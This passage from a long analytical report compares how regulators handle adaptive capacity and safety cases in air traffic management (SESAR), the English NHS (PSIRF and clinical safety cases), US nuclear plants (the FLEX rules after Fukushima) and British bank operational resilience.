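This is good evidence that the method is usable and that developers found it helpful. To demonstrate the benefits definitively, someone would have to give the same design to two groups of assessors, one with the guidance and one without, and see which group found more of the problems that later appeared. That would be expensive, and waiting for the problems to appear would take years. A cheaper test would be to introduce surprises in a simulator and compare how the original design and the one revised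 after the workshops handle them.

### What a regulator asks of a change

*Regulatory perspective on the review and content of a behaviour-based safety case* (Eaton and Barker, 2018) sets out how a regulator should review a change safety case, which covers a modification to an existing system. The case has to predict how the changed system will behave and demonstrate that this behaviour will meet the necessary safety criteria.

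A SESAR-style workshop can supply part of the prediction. Participants might say that controllers now fit in late arrivals by turning aircraft individually, and that the new tool would leave less room for this. That would be important for a reviewer to know, but it wouldn't be enough to accept or reject a safety case. Suppose the provider claimed instead that controllers using the tool at peak traffic will fit an unannounced arrival into the queue within four minutes, with no two aircraft closer than the required separation. Simulator sessions could disprove this claim. Someone would have to justify the four minutes, and the claim would cover only unannounced arrivals, but it is a response claim in the form that Eaton and Barker require.

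European law has much the same requirement. Regulation (EU) 2017/373 sets common requirements for air traffic service providers and the authorities that oversee them. A provider that changes its functional system, meaning its people, procedures and equipment, must assess the safety of the change and give a documented argument that the safety criteria will be satisfied and will remain satisfied. The argument must therefore cover how the system performs over time, not only on the day it opens. If controllers slowly lose a skill that the argument relies on, the argument fails, even if the equipment works as it did at the start.

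The resilience guidance is only loosely connected to this law. The SESAR Joint Undertaking called the project's contribution to standards "indirect" because it came through the SRM. It placed the SRM within the scope of the means of compliance and guidance that accompany the regulation. Such material describes one optional way to meet the requirements, so a provider could comply by another method without analysing resilience.

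### A later assessment, and the guidance since

The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 53B SPR-INTEROP/OSED for V3* (April 2023) is an example of what the SRM produces in practice. It covers tools that help controllers detect and resolve conflicts between flight paths, using more accurate predictions based on data from the aircraft. The assessors used a "failure approach", which deals with faults in the system, and a "success approach", which deals with the system's safety when nothing in it has failed.

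The success approach resembles Safety-II in making assessors look at normal work. But the abnormal conditions it covers also come from a list, which includes bad weather and the sudden closure of airspace. Handling them is mostly robustness in the terms used here, and no heading in the assessment mentions resilience. The resulting requirements are specific, and some are numerical. For example, the frequency of tool failures caused by corrupted aircraft data must not exceed 3.33 × 10⁻⁴.

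Some of its findings nevertheless concern adaptive capacity. In one exercise, an unplanned technical problem cut off the tools' supply of new aircraft data. The tools switched back to conventional predictions and warned the controllers, who reported that their working methods were unaffected. This is real but limited evidence about an unplanned event, since the tools had been designed for exactly that loss. The assessors recommended further investigation.

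In another exercise, most en-route controllers thought human performance was likely to deteriorate in the longer term because people would rely too much on the automation. The assessors still concluded that the tools maintained the level of safety, and the exercises support that for the period they covered. For a total loss of surveillance, the assessment lists "No change with respect to current operations". The new aircraft data can't replace radar, since the reports arrive at least 64 seconds apart and nobody has approved them for that use, so controllers would have to manage as they do now. If years of relying on the tools had weakened their skills, they might manage worse, and "no change" would no longer be true. A resilience workshop ought to connect these two findings, and the provider could then promise regular practice without the tools and set a standard for the controllers to meet.

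It is uncertain whether the workshop guidance is still part of SESAR's method. In 2016 the resilience material was part of the guidance to the SRM. The 2023 assessment cites the December 2018 editions of the SRM and its guidance, but its structure doesn't reflect any of the ten principles. EUROCONTROL has since released an expanded version, the E-SRM, which also covers airspace for drones. Unmanned Airspace's *Eurocontrol publishes expanded safety reference material to address U-space and safety support* lists its uses, including changes under Regulation 2017/373, projects in the current SESAR programme and EUROCONTROL's generic safety cases, but doesn't mention resilience. If the guidance is still in the E-SRM, it at last has a route into safety cases.

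EUROCONTROL's guidance on assessing drone airspace, which applies the E-SRM, suggests that assessment still centres on listing hazards. According to Unmanned Airspace, the assessment report must provide evidence that the assessors have "fully identified safety risks and their mitigations". EUROCONTROL's two white papers, however, started from the premise that nobody can fully describe such systems. An assessor could reconcile the two positions by treating a loss of adaptive capacity as one of the risks to identify, but would have to know to look for it.

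Researchers have also tried to quantify resilience. FARO, a later SESAR project that reported in 2022, used machine learning to extract contributing factors from reports of aircraft coming too close, and built networks of linked probabilities to show how a change in technology, staffing or organisation might affect both safety and resilience. *saFety And Resilience guidelines for aviatiOn*, the project's summary on the EU research portal CORDIS, presents this as proof that quantitative methods can complement qualitative ones. The team showed its results to EASA, but that does not amount to EASA accepting them in a safety case. A model that learns from past reports can estimate the effect of factors that appear in them, but applying it to a kind of event that has never been reported requires assuming that the same factors will matter.

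EASA has reviewed the E-SRM and, according to Unmanned Airspace, set out its advantages and some limitations in a letter. One limitation is that the method covers only standardisation and the phase before industrial development. An assessor at that stage can ask whether a design leaves controllers room to adapt. Once the system is running, each control centre's own managers and inspectors have to establish whether the centre has enough rested and practised people to use that room.

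## The English NHS: Safety-II in policy and safety cases in hospitals

In the 2015 healthcare version of EUROCONTROL's white paper on Safety-II, Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite pointed out that airlines can cancel flights in bad weather, but a hospital usually has to keep treating patients however short of staff or beds it is. Hospital staff therefore have to adapt at least as often as air traffic controllers do.

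Between 2011 and 2016, a programme got hospital teams in the English National Health Service (NHS) to write safety cases for the care they provided. These dealt with hazards that the teams could list. The NHS has since separately made Safety-II part of its national policy on patient safety, which encourages hospitals to learn from ordinary work but doesn't require a safety case.

### Safety-II becomes national policy

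The 2015 paper repeats EUROCONTROL's illustration of one event in 10,000 ending badly, but it acknowledges that hospitals do much worse, with a failure rate of a few percent of patients, or up to 10% depending on how one counts. This weakens its argument that Safety-I leaves managers with nothing to measure. A hospital that harms 5% of its patients has plenty of failures to count, and it can show improvement if the figure falls to 4%.

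The argument for leaving staff room to adapt is stronger in healthcare. Some publicly funded health systems have more than 2,000 policies technically in force, and a guideline on a common condition such as headache or asthma can run to 50 pages. An emergency doctor who read and applied every page for each patient would have almost no time left for treatment. Staff have to decide what to leave out, and managers who never watch them work won't know how they decide.

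The paper advises managers to study successes, to pick events for study by how often they happen rather than how severe they are, to stay alert to possible failure, and to give staff time to reflect. One stated aim is to "maintain the adaptive capacity to respond effectively to the inevitable surprises". However, a hospital could follow all this advice without showing anyone that it has that capacity, and the paper doesn't discuss safety cases.

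NHS England, which leads the health service, published *The NHS Patient Safety Strategy* in July 2019. The strategy's target is to save almost 1,000 extra lives and £100 million each year through a better safety culture and better systems for reporting, training and improvement. Safety-II is one of many ideas in it. The law firm Capsticks told its clients in *The new NHS patient safety strategy brings together a number of initiatives* that Safety-II training would go into the national patient safety syllabus and the new incident reporting system. In *Reflections on four years of the NHS patient safety strategy*, NHS England renewed its promise to learn from where things go well.

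A hospital can meet a training requirement by sending staff on courses, without having to show that they cope any better with surprises afterwards.

### What PSIRF requires of a hospital

The Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF) has more force because hospitals' NHS contracts require them to follow it. *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On* (Couto and Welch, 2026) reports that NHS England introduced PSIRF in August 2022 and made it mandatory from autumn 2023 for all trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals.

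The Patient Safety Incident Response Framework replaced the Serious Incident Framework, under which trusts had to investigate every incident that met the definition of "serious". *Closing investigations*, a study of the old policy, notes that this definition ran to almost two pages. Trusts can now choose which incidents to investigate in depth, using a plan that reflects their own main risks. For other incidents, they can use lighter methods such as an after action review, a structured discussion among the people involved.

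The "response" in PSIRF's name comes after an incident, when the trust carries out a "learning response" to find out why it happened. Hollnagel's potential to respond is what staff do while something is going wrong. PSIRF is therefore mostly about the potential to learn, with some monitoring and anticipation.

NHS England's *Oversight roles and responsibilities specification* (2022) divides oversight among three bodies: the trust's own board; the integrated care board (ICB), which coordinates health services in its area; and the Care Quality Commission (CQC), the national regulator.

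| What the trust has to do | Who checks | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Write an incident response policy and plan, and review them at least every four years | The ICB approves both | Process |
| Give a board member with up-to-date safety skills responsibility for PSIRF | The trust's board | Capability |
| Train the people who lead learning responses, and give them enough time and money | The trust's board and the ICB, by asking questions | Capability |
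| Produce a report on every full investigation | The trust's board signs it off, and CQC may compare it with national standards | Process |
| Monitor whether the resulting safety actions bring improvement | The trust's board, the ICB and CQC | Process |

None of these is a response claim. The capability claims are about the trust's capacity to investigate incidents, not a ward's capacity to handle them. The ICB's approval is also fairly weak evidence, since it means that the trust followed the guidance in writing its documents and that they meet the national standards or contain a plan to meet them.

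Boards and ICBs also get lists of open questions to ask, some of which would interest a resilience engineer. A board might ask how the trust supports people who bring bad news or surprises, and an ICB might ask whether teams get the chance to learn when things go well. But NHS England tells ICBs that they shouldn't request a report or set numerical targets against these questions, because it worries that monitoring leads to gaming and box-ticking. That worry is reasonable, since a target for the number of investigations would bring back much of what PSIRF was meant to end. Without targets, though, a trust can hardly fail. If an ICB asks whether staff have protected time for this work and the trust answers "mostly", NHS England gives no threshold for deciding whether that is enough.

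CQC can go further, because it assesses whether a trust responds effectively to incidents and whether change and improvement follow. Its evidence still comes from incidents that have already happened. A trust has to show that it has a learning process that leads to improvement, but not that the staff on a given shift could handle something new.

### Evaluations of PSIRF

The National Institute for Health and Care Research funded the Response Study, a four-year national evaluation of PSIRF that was due to run until May 2026. Narrower studies have examined how well trusts investigate and what they recommend afterwards.

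The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates safety problems across the NHS in England and trains NHS staff. Its October 2025 report, *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*, draws on interviews with HSSIB's own investigators and teachers. They said that NHS staff liked the move away from blaming individuals, but that few had the expertise to use the new methods. They also said that staff had picked up "the language" of systems thinking but often applied it superficially.

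By July 2025, 21,952 people had enrolled on HSSIB's introductory course and 6,598 (30%) had completed it, though some of the others may still have been taking it. Most of those who attended HSSIB's support sessions had no other training in the methods, and HSSIB had never designed the course to equip people to use them unaided. An inspector who counted certificates would therefore overestimate the trust's ability to use the methods. HSSIB's evidence is second-hand, and HSSIB has begun to provide the kind of practical training it recommends, but its admission about its own course is credible.

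Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, compared seven investigation reports that a mental health trust wrote under the old framework with seven that it wrote under PSIRF. They graded the reports from 0 to 2 on eight questions, and the average rose from 1.09 to 1.73. Under PSIRF, the investigators involved patients and families much more, and paid more attention to the system around the people who had made mistakes. The grading tool was designed for the new approach, so the score partly measures whether the trust had adopted it.

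The recommendations improved less. Challinor and colleagues sorted them by a standard ranking of risk controls, which rates removing a hazard as most effective, designing a barrier against it next, and administrative controls such as training and procedures last. Administrative controls made up 82% of the recommendations under the old framework and 89% under PSIRF. The difference could easily be chance because there were so few reports, but they show no sign of the shift to stronger controls that reformers had hoped for.

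This ranking isn't a fair test of adaptive capacity, because it puts training in the bottom category even if the training teaches nurses to handle the unexpected. The detailed counts are more informative. Recommendations to update a procedure, remind staff of a standard or check compliance made up about a quarter of the total under the old framework and almost half under PSIRF. Two of the older recommendations, but none of the newer ones, would have changed the workforce. The newer reports all concerned violent or other non-accidental deaths, which may explain part of the change. Still, after the trust adopted a framework influenced by Safety-II, its investigators mostly responded to deaths by adding or enforcing rules.

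Some overseers think they see less than they did before PSIRF. In a report quoted by the trade publication Healthcare Leader, patient safety specialists said PSIRF had "eroded assurance activities and patient safety oversight". Many ICBs felt detached from incidents, and sometimes first heard of one when a journalist asked for a statement. According to the same report, the old framework had also left ICBs with an incomplete view of risks that crossed organisations. HSSIB also called for greater oversight. NHS England replied that it had commissioned two regional innovation bodies in April 2025 to help ICBs with their role.

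This would matter a good deal if a trust ever put PSIRF into a safety case, because the trust would be claiming that it learns from incidents, and the ICB checking the claim might not know which incidents had occurred.

### The 2025 review of patient safety

The government asked Penny Dash, who now chairs NHS England, to review the organisations responsible for patient safety. The resulting *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2025) concluded that the NHS had put considerable resources into safety over the previous 5 to 10 years but had seen "relatively small improvements". New safety bodies cost at least £60 million a year, and government-sponsored reviews and inquiries had cost at least another £100 million.

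This is disappointing, but it doesn't settle whether Safety-II works, because PSIRF had been mandatory for less than two years when the review appeared in July 2025. NHS England's more positive estimate, that by June 2023 the strategy was halfway to saving 1,000 extra lives a year, doesn't settle it either, because trusts didn't yet have to use PSIRF.

According to the review, patients have about 600 million interactions with the NHS each year. Trusts carry out up to 3,000 full investigations and about 15,000 other learning responses, which together amount to roughly one for every 33,000 interactions. Trusts could never investigate everything, so PSIRF is right to let them choose. But these responses follow safety events, and they leave out nearly all of the ordinary work that Safety-II researchers most want to study.

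Inquiries have produced recommendations faster than hospitals can absorb them. The Thirlwall Inquiry counted more than 1,400 recommendations from 30 inquiries over 30 years, including only those on matters within its own terms of reference. Most recommendations come without any estimate of their cost or effect. According to the Department of Health and Social Care, the recommendations confuse staff and move clinicians into supervisory jobs checking that other clinicians follow them. This can reduce a hospital's adaptive capacity, because each new check takes time that staff might need in an emergency.

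Headcount is poor evidence of reserves. Between 2013–14 and 2023–24, acute hospitals increased their nurses by 34% and their doctors by 37%, while occupied bed days rose by only 3%. A hospital that cited these figures as evidence of more slack would also have to account for a 23% rise in activity weighted for the type of treatment and a 79% rise in the number of nurse managers. To support a capability claim about a night shift, it would need to show who was on the ward at three in the morning and what else they had to do.

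Dash also criticised the NHS for standardising its core processes less than aviation, rail and other high-risk industries do. Standardisation is compatible, up to a point, with the Safety-II case for leaving people free to adjust. If every ward hands over patients in the same way, a nurse on an unfamiliar ward has more attention left for the patient who doesn't fit the pattern. The two conflict when a rule forbids the adjustment that an unusual patient needs.

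The government has accepted the review's recommendations, as the health minister Merron (2026) told Parliament in a written answer. Dash (2026) submitted the review to the committee of MPs examining the Health Bill. One recommendation is that CQC should assess the boards of larger organisations on their ability to improve care while balancing risks. An inspector could use that to ask what reserves a board keeps for surprises, but would not have to.

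### Thirteen safety cases

The Safer Clinical Systems programme was an attempt to bring risk management from hazardous industries into hospitals. A team at Warwick University developed it with money from the Health Foundation, a charity. Eight hospital sites, seven in England and one in Scotland, took part from 2011 to 2014. Five of them continued until 2016, together with one new site.

At each site, a team of clinicians picked a clinical pathway, the steps in caring for a certain group of patients. One team chose the handover between daytime and out-of-hours staff, and others chose prescribing on an emergency admissions unit or the treatment of sepsis. The team mapped the pathway, looked for hazards, introduced controls and wrote a safety case. The case was supposed to end with a safety claim about the pathway and a confidence argument explaining how the team had made the risks as low as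 reasonably practicable.

Liberati, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?*, studied the programme through 143 interviews across the nine sites and an analysis of the 13 safety cases that the teams submitted. A fourteenth was due, but one site never produced it. The documents varied enormously:

| | Median | Range | Cases with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages, including summary and appendices | 43 | 14–360 | 13 |
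| Hazards or ways of failing | 22 | 5–99 | 11 |
| High-risk hazards | 7.5 | 4–36 | 8 |
| Measures for monitoring safety | 5.5 | 3–13 | 12 |

One pathway is unlikely to have had twenty times as many hazards as another. The teams chose pathways of different sizes, struggled to decide where each one began and ended, and had different amounts of skill and time. A regulator comparing the cases couldn't have treated a short list of hazards as a sign of a safe pathway.

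The teams were much better at describing hazards than at showing that they had controlled them. None of the 13 cases made an unambiguous safety claim with a strong confidence argument behind it, and no team explicitly discussed whether it had reduced risks as low as reasonably practicable. Some teams set out to make a safety claim but instead listed what they had done during the project, which, of the four kinds of claim, is a process claim.

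This was partly because they were new to the work. Nuclear and oil companies employ specialists to write their safety cases, while these authors were clinicians with other jobs. But many of them also had nothing reassuring to report. One team found 99 ways in which its pathway could fail, and wrote that reliability was still unacceptably low and the pathway needed radical redesign. Conlin and colleagues had wanted industrial operators to be this frank about limitations, but a safety case with that conclusion is an argument against operating. A regulator can keep an oil platform shut until the operator has improved it, but closing a hospital's emergency unit would put other patients at risk.

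Some of the hazards came from staffing levels, computer systems that couldn't exchange data, and delays in discharging patients. The clinical teams couldn't fix these problems, so some used the safety case to get the board's attention. But Liberati and colleagues found that boards often couldn't fix them either, because the solutions depended on other organisations or the health system as a whole.

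Board members also had to decide how much priority to give a hazard that hadn't yet hurt anyone. One senior leader compared this to councils waiting for a death before they pay for a pedestrian crossing. Others worried that a safety case would draw money to the pathway that happened to have one, while worse problems elsewhere went without. Boards would find it even harder to prioritise a claim about adaptive capacity, because the teams could at least name the hazards they wanted money for, whereas a board can't say what spare capacity will be needed for.

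The study is only indirect evidence about such claims. The teams argued that they had controlled known hazards, not that staff could handle unknown ones. They also wrote the cases for their own boards, and no regulator received them. If a licence had been at stake, boards might have found more money and the teams might have argued harder, or the teams might have written more favourable and less honest cases. Still, a hospital that can't show it controls the hazards on its list has a weak basis for claiming it will cope with others. A claim about reserves would also depend on staffing, which was among the things boards could control least.

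### Safety cases for health software

Two national standards make safety cases compulsory for health software in England, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy it. Each party must appoint a clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician trained in risk management. Each must also keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case report, which covers the system at a defined point in its life. Neither standard requires a regulator to approve the reports before the software goes live.

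It is easier to make a safety case for software than for a clinical pathway, because software has a clearer boundary and an identifiable manufacturer. Having two reports also helps address the gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done. The manufacturer has to imagine how nurses will use a prescribing system, while the hospital can watch them use it and add what it learns to its own hazard log.

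These reports are mainly about listed hazards, but they can depend on people adapting. For example, a hospital might plan for nurses to go back to paper charts if its electronic prescribing system fails. It could make the response claim that every ward will have a correct paper chart for each patient within 30 minutes of a failure, whatever caused it. An unannounced drill could prove the claim false. As with the air traffic controllers who came to rely on automation, the main defeater is lost skill, since a nurse who qualified last year may never have used a paper chart. The report describes the hospital at one point in time, so the hospital would have to repeat the drill as its staff changed.

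### Whether safety cases could still help

Mark Sujan and Ibrahim Habli, two safety researchers, replied to the study of the 13 cases in a 2024 editorial, *Changing the patient safety mindset*, and argued that safety cases could still help healthcare. Habli had himself earlier questioned the evidence for the method. Sujan had led a review of safety cases in several industries, which Liberati and colleagues report as concluding that healthcare organisations could use them to understand and explain their current level of risk, despite the differences in regulation.

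The interviews support this more modest use. Staff valued the chance to look for hazards before anyone got hurt. One participant had found that, even after years in the same hospital, nobody on the team had realised some of the things their colleagues did. Safety-II researchers would call this discovering work-as-done, and the team did it while preparing a conventional safety case. But the benefit went mostly to the people who wrote the case. A regulator who received only the finished document would have learned about the hazards but not whether the pathway was safe enough.

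The Health Foundation is about the closest link between the two histories. It paid for the safety cases, and it published a framework that NHS England quotes when telling overseers to let organisations "demonstrate [improvement], rather than compliance with prescriptive, centrally mandated measures". Regulators who rely on safety cases have a similar reason for asking operators to make their own argument. But PSIRF's overseers don't ask for a claim that could turn out to be false, or for an argument linking that claim to evidence.

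A hospital could combine the two approaches. For the handover to the out-of-hours team, for example, it could claim that a senior doctor will reach any patient who suddenly gets worse at night within 20 minutes of a nurse's call. This claim would cover deterioration from causes the hospital hadn't listed, and it would be much easier to test than the water company's promise about contamination. With eight such calls a night, the hospital would have about 2,900 response times a year, and it could use PSIRF to investigate slow responses and revise the claim.

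The hospital would still have to show that 20 minutes is soon enough, which it isn't for a cardiac arrest. It would also need a plan for two patients getting worse at once. The obvious plan is a second doctor with no other duties, but the board may not be able to find or pay for one.

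## Rules that accept a response capacity: nuclear plants, banks and medical software

A hospital can promise that a senior doctor will arrive within 20 minutes without knowing in advance why a patient will get worse. American nuclear plants and British banks already have to make promises of this kind, and their regulators don't demand a full list of causes first. Under a seemingly similar arrangement, makers of medical software can have future changes approved in advance, but only changes they have already thought of.

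### Cooling nuclear fuel without knowing what failed

A reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. Operators have to remove this decay heat, and most plants rely on electric power to do so. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in Japan from the grid, and its emergency diesel generators started as they should. About 40 minutes later, the first tsunami wave flooded the site, and Units 1 to 5 lost all alternating current. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Issuance of Order to Modify Licenses with Regard to Requirements for Mitigation* (2012), operators lost the ability to cool the fuel in Unit 1 after several hours, in Unit 3 after about 36 hours and in Unit 2 after about 70 hours. At Units 2 and 3, they had more than a day in which suitable portable equipment might have saved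 the fuel.

NRC issued the order, numbered EA-12-049, to every American power reactor operator in March 2012. Operators had to be able to maintain or restore three functions: cooling the reactor core, keeping the containment intact so that it holds in radioactive material, and cooling the pools that store spent fuel. They had to assume that the site had lost all alternating current and its normal access to the water that carries heat away, and that every reactor on the site was affected at once. The response has three phases:

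1. Staff use equipment already installed in the plant.
2. They bring in portable equipment and supplies kept on site.
3. They obtain enough equipment and supplies from elsewhere to continue indefinitely.

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, had proposed this approach in December 2011 under the name FLEX. Its guide, NEI 12-06, sets out how a plant can comply, and NRC endorsed it in *Compliance with Order EA-12-049* (2012). In 2019, NRC turned the order into a permanent regulation, 10 CFR 50.155.

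Some commenters on the draft regulation wanted it to name particular threats, such as solar storms, cyberattacks on the electric grid and explosions in nearby gas lines. NRC declined, and explained why in *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019). A plant's design basis is the set of conditions its designers had to provide for. Events beyond it have no upper limit, so a list of them would never be complete. NRC instead specified a damage state, which describes what has stopped working without specifying the cause.

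Like IEC 62853, the nuclear rule describes events by their effect. The planner has to work out how to get water to the fuel without the usual electricity, whether the cause is a solar storm, a flood or something nobody thought of. This works because many causes lead to the same few losses, and everyone agrees which losses would be dangerous.

NRC acknowledged that one can always imagine a worse event, such as a meteorite impact, that would defeat the FLEX strategies. The operator therefore makes a response claim about a stated damage state and supports it with capability claims about pumps, generators and trained staff.

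Engineers can also calculate the time available, which the water company could not do for an unknown contaminant. Decay heat depends on how long and at what power the reactor has been running, not on what cut off the electricity. To make the deadlines strict, the analysis assumes that the reactor has run at full power for 100 days. Each operator calculated how quickly staff would have to complete the critical actions at its own plant and checked that they could. Control room staff did timed drills in simulators, and staff who would work elsewhere on the site physically walked through their tasks.

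The regulation fixes what site staff must achieve within those deadlines but leaves much of the method to them. The NRC considered step-by-step procedures unnecessary for many parts of the response, since staff would have to adapt the strategies to the damage they found. They can connect portable equipment in several ways, and training is mandatory because they need to know which way suits the situation. This comes closer to requiring adaptive capacity than anything in the air traffic or hospital rules.

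NRC will rely on improvisation at reactors that have closed permanently. Spent fuel produces less heat every year, so the water in its pool would take longer to boil away. Once an operator shows that there would be enough time to bring in outside help, it no longer needs the FLEX strategies, but it must keep its plans for large fires and explosions. NRC's reason is that there would be "ample time to enable ad hoc action". It can accept an unplanned response because it knows roughly how long people would have to work one out.

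### What the operator submits, and who checks it

Operators had to send NRC an integrated plan by 28 February 2013, showing how they would comply, and then report progress every six months. They had to finish within two refuelling cycles of submitting the plan, and by the end of 2016 at the latest. NRC staff reviewed the plans, and inspectors then visited the plants to check that the operators had carried them out.

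The inspectors found nothing wrong at many sites, according to the NRC's *Temporary Instruction (TI) 2515/191 Summary of Findings*. At the Clinton plant, the operator had not shown by adequate analysis that a temporary hose could cool a diesel generator sufficiently. At Davis-Besse, the operator had failed to keep a room at a suitable temperature for FLEX to work. The NRC rated both findings green, its lowest level of significance, but either fault could stop equipment from working when staff needed it. An inspector could find both faults without knowing what the emergency would be.

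Portable machines, however, are in storage most of the time, and the first industry study of their reliability found that most were more likely to fail than similar installed machines. According to the NRC's presentation of the results, portable diesel generators were three times as likely as installed ones to fail to start and five times as likely to fail while running. One type of motor-driven pump was 80 times as likely to fail while running.

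These multiples are uncertain. For some measures of reliability, covering 54 of the 582 pieces of equipment, the analysts had data from fewer than 50 attempted uses or fewer than 100 hours of running, so they relied partly on figures for installed machines and on engineering judgement. NRC's auditors also found that the study didn't explicitly define failure. Some tests counted as successful starts because staff used available battery charging cables. Westinghouse, the reactor company, issued a revised version of *FLEX Equipment Data Collection and Analysis* (2022), so the multiples may have changed.

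NEI's guide calls for a spare set of equipment in case a set fails, so a site with two reactors has three sets. If each set independently had a 10% chance of failing, a site with only two sets would have a 19% chance that at least one reactor had no working set. A third set would reduce that to 2.8%, because at least two sets would have to fail. The real benefit is probably smaller, since the same people maintain all three sets and may make the same mistake on each.

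### Where the nuclear rule is weak

The cause of the emergency matters again when the operator decides where to keep the portable equipment, which has to survive whatever disabled the rest of the plant. The current regulation, eCFR's *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*, requires the operator to reasonably protect this equipment against natural phenomena "equivalent in magnitude" to those assumed in the plant's design. A shed that would stay dry in the design flood could be under water in a larger one, which is one of the events FLEX is meant for.

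NRC knew about this problem. NRC staff noted in a paper on flooding that when the agency had re-examined hazards at existing plants, newer methods had sometimes produced levels above the design basis. After Fukushima, NRC told operators to reassess their earthquake and flood hazards, and the draft regulation would have required FLEX to work at the new levels. The final regulation left out this requirement, and NRC dealt with the issue plant by plant. An operator can reduce the risk by storing sets of equipment in two places, but it then has to consider which events could reach both.

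The timing analysis also has a gap, because it assumes that the plant's batteries still work. Units 1 and 2 at Fukushima lost their direct current early, and some commenters argued that a rule that didn't assume this loss would miss part of the accident's lesson. NRC responded by requiring contingencies for it. Staff would go to a pump that needs no alternating current and operate it by hand. They would read instruments with portable meters, although NRC acknowledged that many sensors need more specialised equipment. These contingencies are useful, but the analysis still calculates its deadlines for a milder accident than the one that led to the rule.

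The draft would also have set requirements for drills, staffing levels, communications and a defined chain of command. NRC removed them all, and the commissioners approved the final version by three votes to two in January 2019, as Power Magazine reported in *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events*. The Backfit Rule generally prevents NRC from imposing a new requirement on existing plants unless it is needed for adequate protection or would bring a substantial safety gain that justifies the cost. NRC concluded that the 2012 order already provided adequate protection and that the extra requirements would add too little. It also argued that compulsory staffing rules could discourage operators from developing strategies that need fewer people.

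That argument makes sense for a future reactor that can cool itself for days. At existing plants, the response is mostly manual, so it depends on having enough people who know what to do. The industry guidance still includes drills, once every eight years. One commenter wanted them at least every three years because skills decline, but NRC kept the longer interval, which matches other emergency exercises. Somebody could therefore work at a plant for seven years without taking part in a drill. The timed checks from the original programme show what the staff at the time could do, and the operator needs newer evidence to make the same claim about their successors.

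Operators can change their FLEX arrangements without NRC's approval if they first demonstrate and document that they will still comply. Some commenters wanted NRC to approve any change that made the strategies less effective. NRC replied that effectiveness would often be hard to judge. A larger pump, for example, delivers more water but uses up its fuel sooner. NRC relies on inspectors to find bad changes. Their procedure has called for them to look at one FLEX test per site each year, which is a small sample. Inspectors do find lapses, and in 2024 NRC cited the Peach Bottom plant under the same regulation for incorrectly storing a pump that was part of its plans for responding to extensive damage.

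Inspections may become less frequent. In March 2026, NRC approved an inspection programme that Nuclear News described as leaner and more focused on risk. In July, it proposed a wider reform of reactor licensing, including a formal definition of "beyond design basis event" and safety assessments that concentrate on "credible, realistic risks". According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, NRC hoped to consider a final version around the end of the year. Concentrating on credible events saves effort, but FLEX is valuable partly because it lets plants prepare for an event's effects without first deciding whether its cause is credible.

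### Impact tolerances for banks

British financial regulators also tell firms to start from the loss of a service. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and markets. In March 2021, they published coordinated rules on operational resilience, which the PRA explains in supervisory statement SS1/21 and the FCA in policy statement PS21/3.

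A firm must identify its important business services. These are services to people outside the firm, such as making payments, whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to customers or threaten the financial system. For each service, the firm must set an impact tolerance, the maximum disruption it considers tolerable, which must include a length of time. Firms had to do this by 31 March 2022, and had until 31 March 2025 to ensure they could stay within their tolerances during severe but plausible disruption.

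The firm sets the tolerance assuming the disruption has already happened, so it doesn't need to estimate how likely the disruption was. This avoids some of the difficulty with ALARP. If a bank needs an extra engineer on the night shift to restore payments in time, the board can see why the post is needed, even if nobody can estimate the probability of the failure.

For the time condition, the impact tolerance is the bank's estimate of the time to serious harm. A nuclear operator can calculate its deadline from decay heat, but a bank has to judge how long its customers can manage without the service. The bank may be tempted to choose a tolerance it already knows it can meet, so a supervisor should ask how the bank arrived at the figure before asking whether it can meet it.

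The bank records its reasoning in a self-assessment, which covers its services and their tolerances, the people, technology and suppliers each service depends on, and the tests and the weaknesses they revealed. The board must approve the document, and the regulators can ask to see it. Unlike an offshore operator with its safety case, a bank doesn't need the regulators' approval of its self-assessment to operate.

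Under the FCA's testing rules, firms must consider corrupted or deleted data, the loss of technology, the absence of key people or buildings, the failure of a supplier and disruption at other firms. Like the NRC's damage state, these scenarios describe what has gone wrong for the service without specifying the cause. But each bank designs its own scenarios and decides how severe a plausible one can be. It could leave out the worst combinations because they seem far-fetched, and the supervisor would have to notice the omission. Managers can measure the recovery time by switching a live service to its backup system, but if they only discuss the scenario around a table, they can only estimate it.

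Firms don't have to publish their self-assessments, so outsiders have had to judge their readiness largely from their outages. In March 2025, just before the deadline, the House of Commons Treasury Committee published figures from nine large banks and building societies. They had suffered at least 158 technology failures since January 2023, with 803 hours of disruption in total, or about five hours per failure. That average would be well within a tolerance of 24 hours. The total is embarrassing, but it doesn't show that the banks were breaching their tolerances, and ordinary failures are little evidence of how they would handle an extreme one.

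The Barclays outage that began on 31 January 2025 shows why a time limit alone may not be enough. Barclays told the committee that 56% of online payments had failed because of a severe slowdown in its mainframe computer. The service was only partly down, so a tolerance that counted only hours without service would not make clear when to start counting. 31 January was also payday for many customers and the last day for filing tax returns, when even a short delay could do unusual harm. The rules allow banks to add other measures to the time limit, such as the number of failed payments, and to take busy periods into account.

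Fast recovery can also conflict with safety. If an attacker has altered account records, a bank that quickly restores payments from those records could meet its time limit but send money to the wrong people. The bank needs to define the function as making correct payments, and its tests have to check the data as well as the recovery time.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, covers only disruption to information and communication technology, while the British rules also cover the loss of staff or a building. DORA is more detailed in other respects. It requires financial firms to manage technology risks, report major incidents and test their systems. Authorities also select some firms for more advanced tests, normally at least every three years, in which testers imitate real attackers against live systems. These tests provide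 better evidence than a discussion because the testers can choose a route that the firm's managers hadn't considered. DORA also gives European authorities direct oversight of technology suppliers that they designate as critical, which matters because a bank by itself can do little to test whether a cloud company could restore service to hundreds of banks at once.

### Changes to medical software agreed in advance

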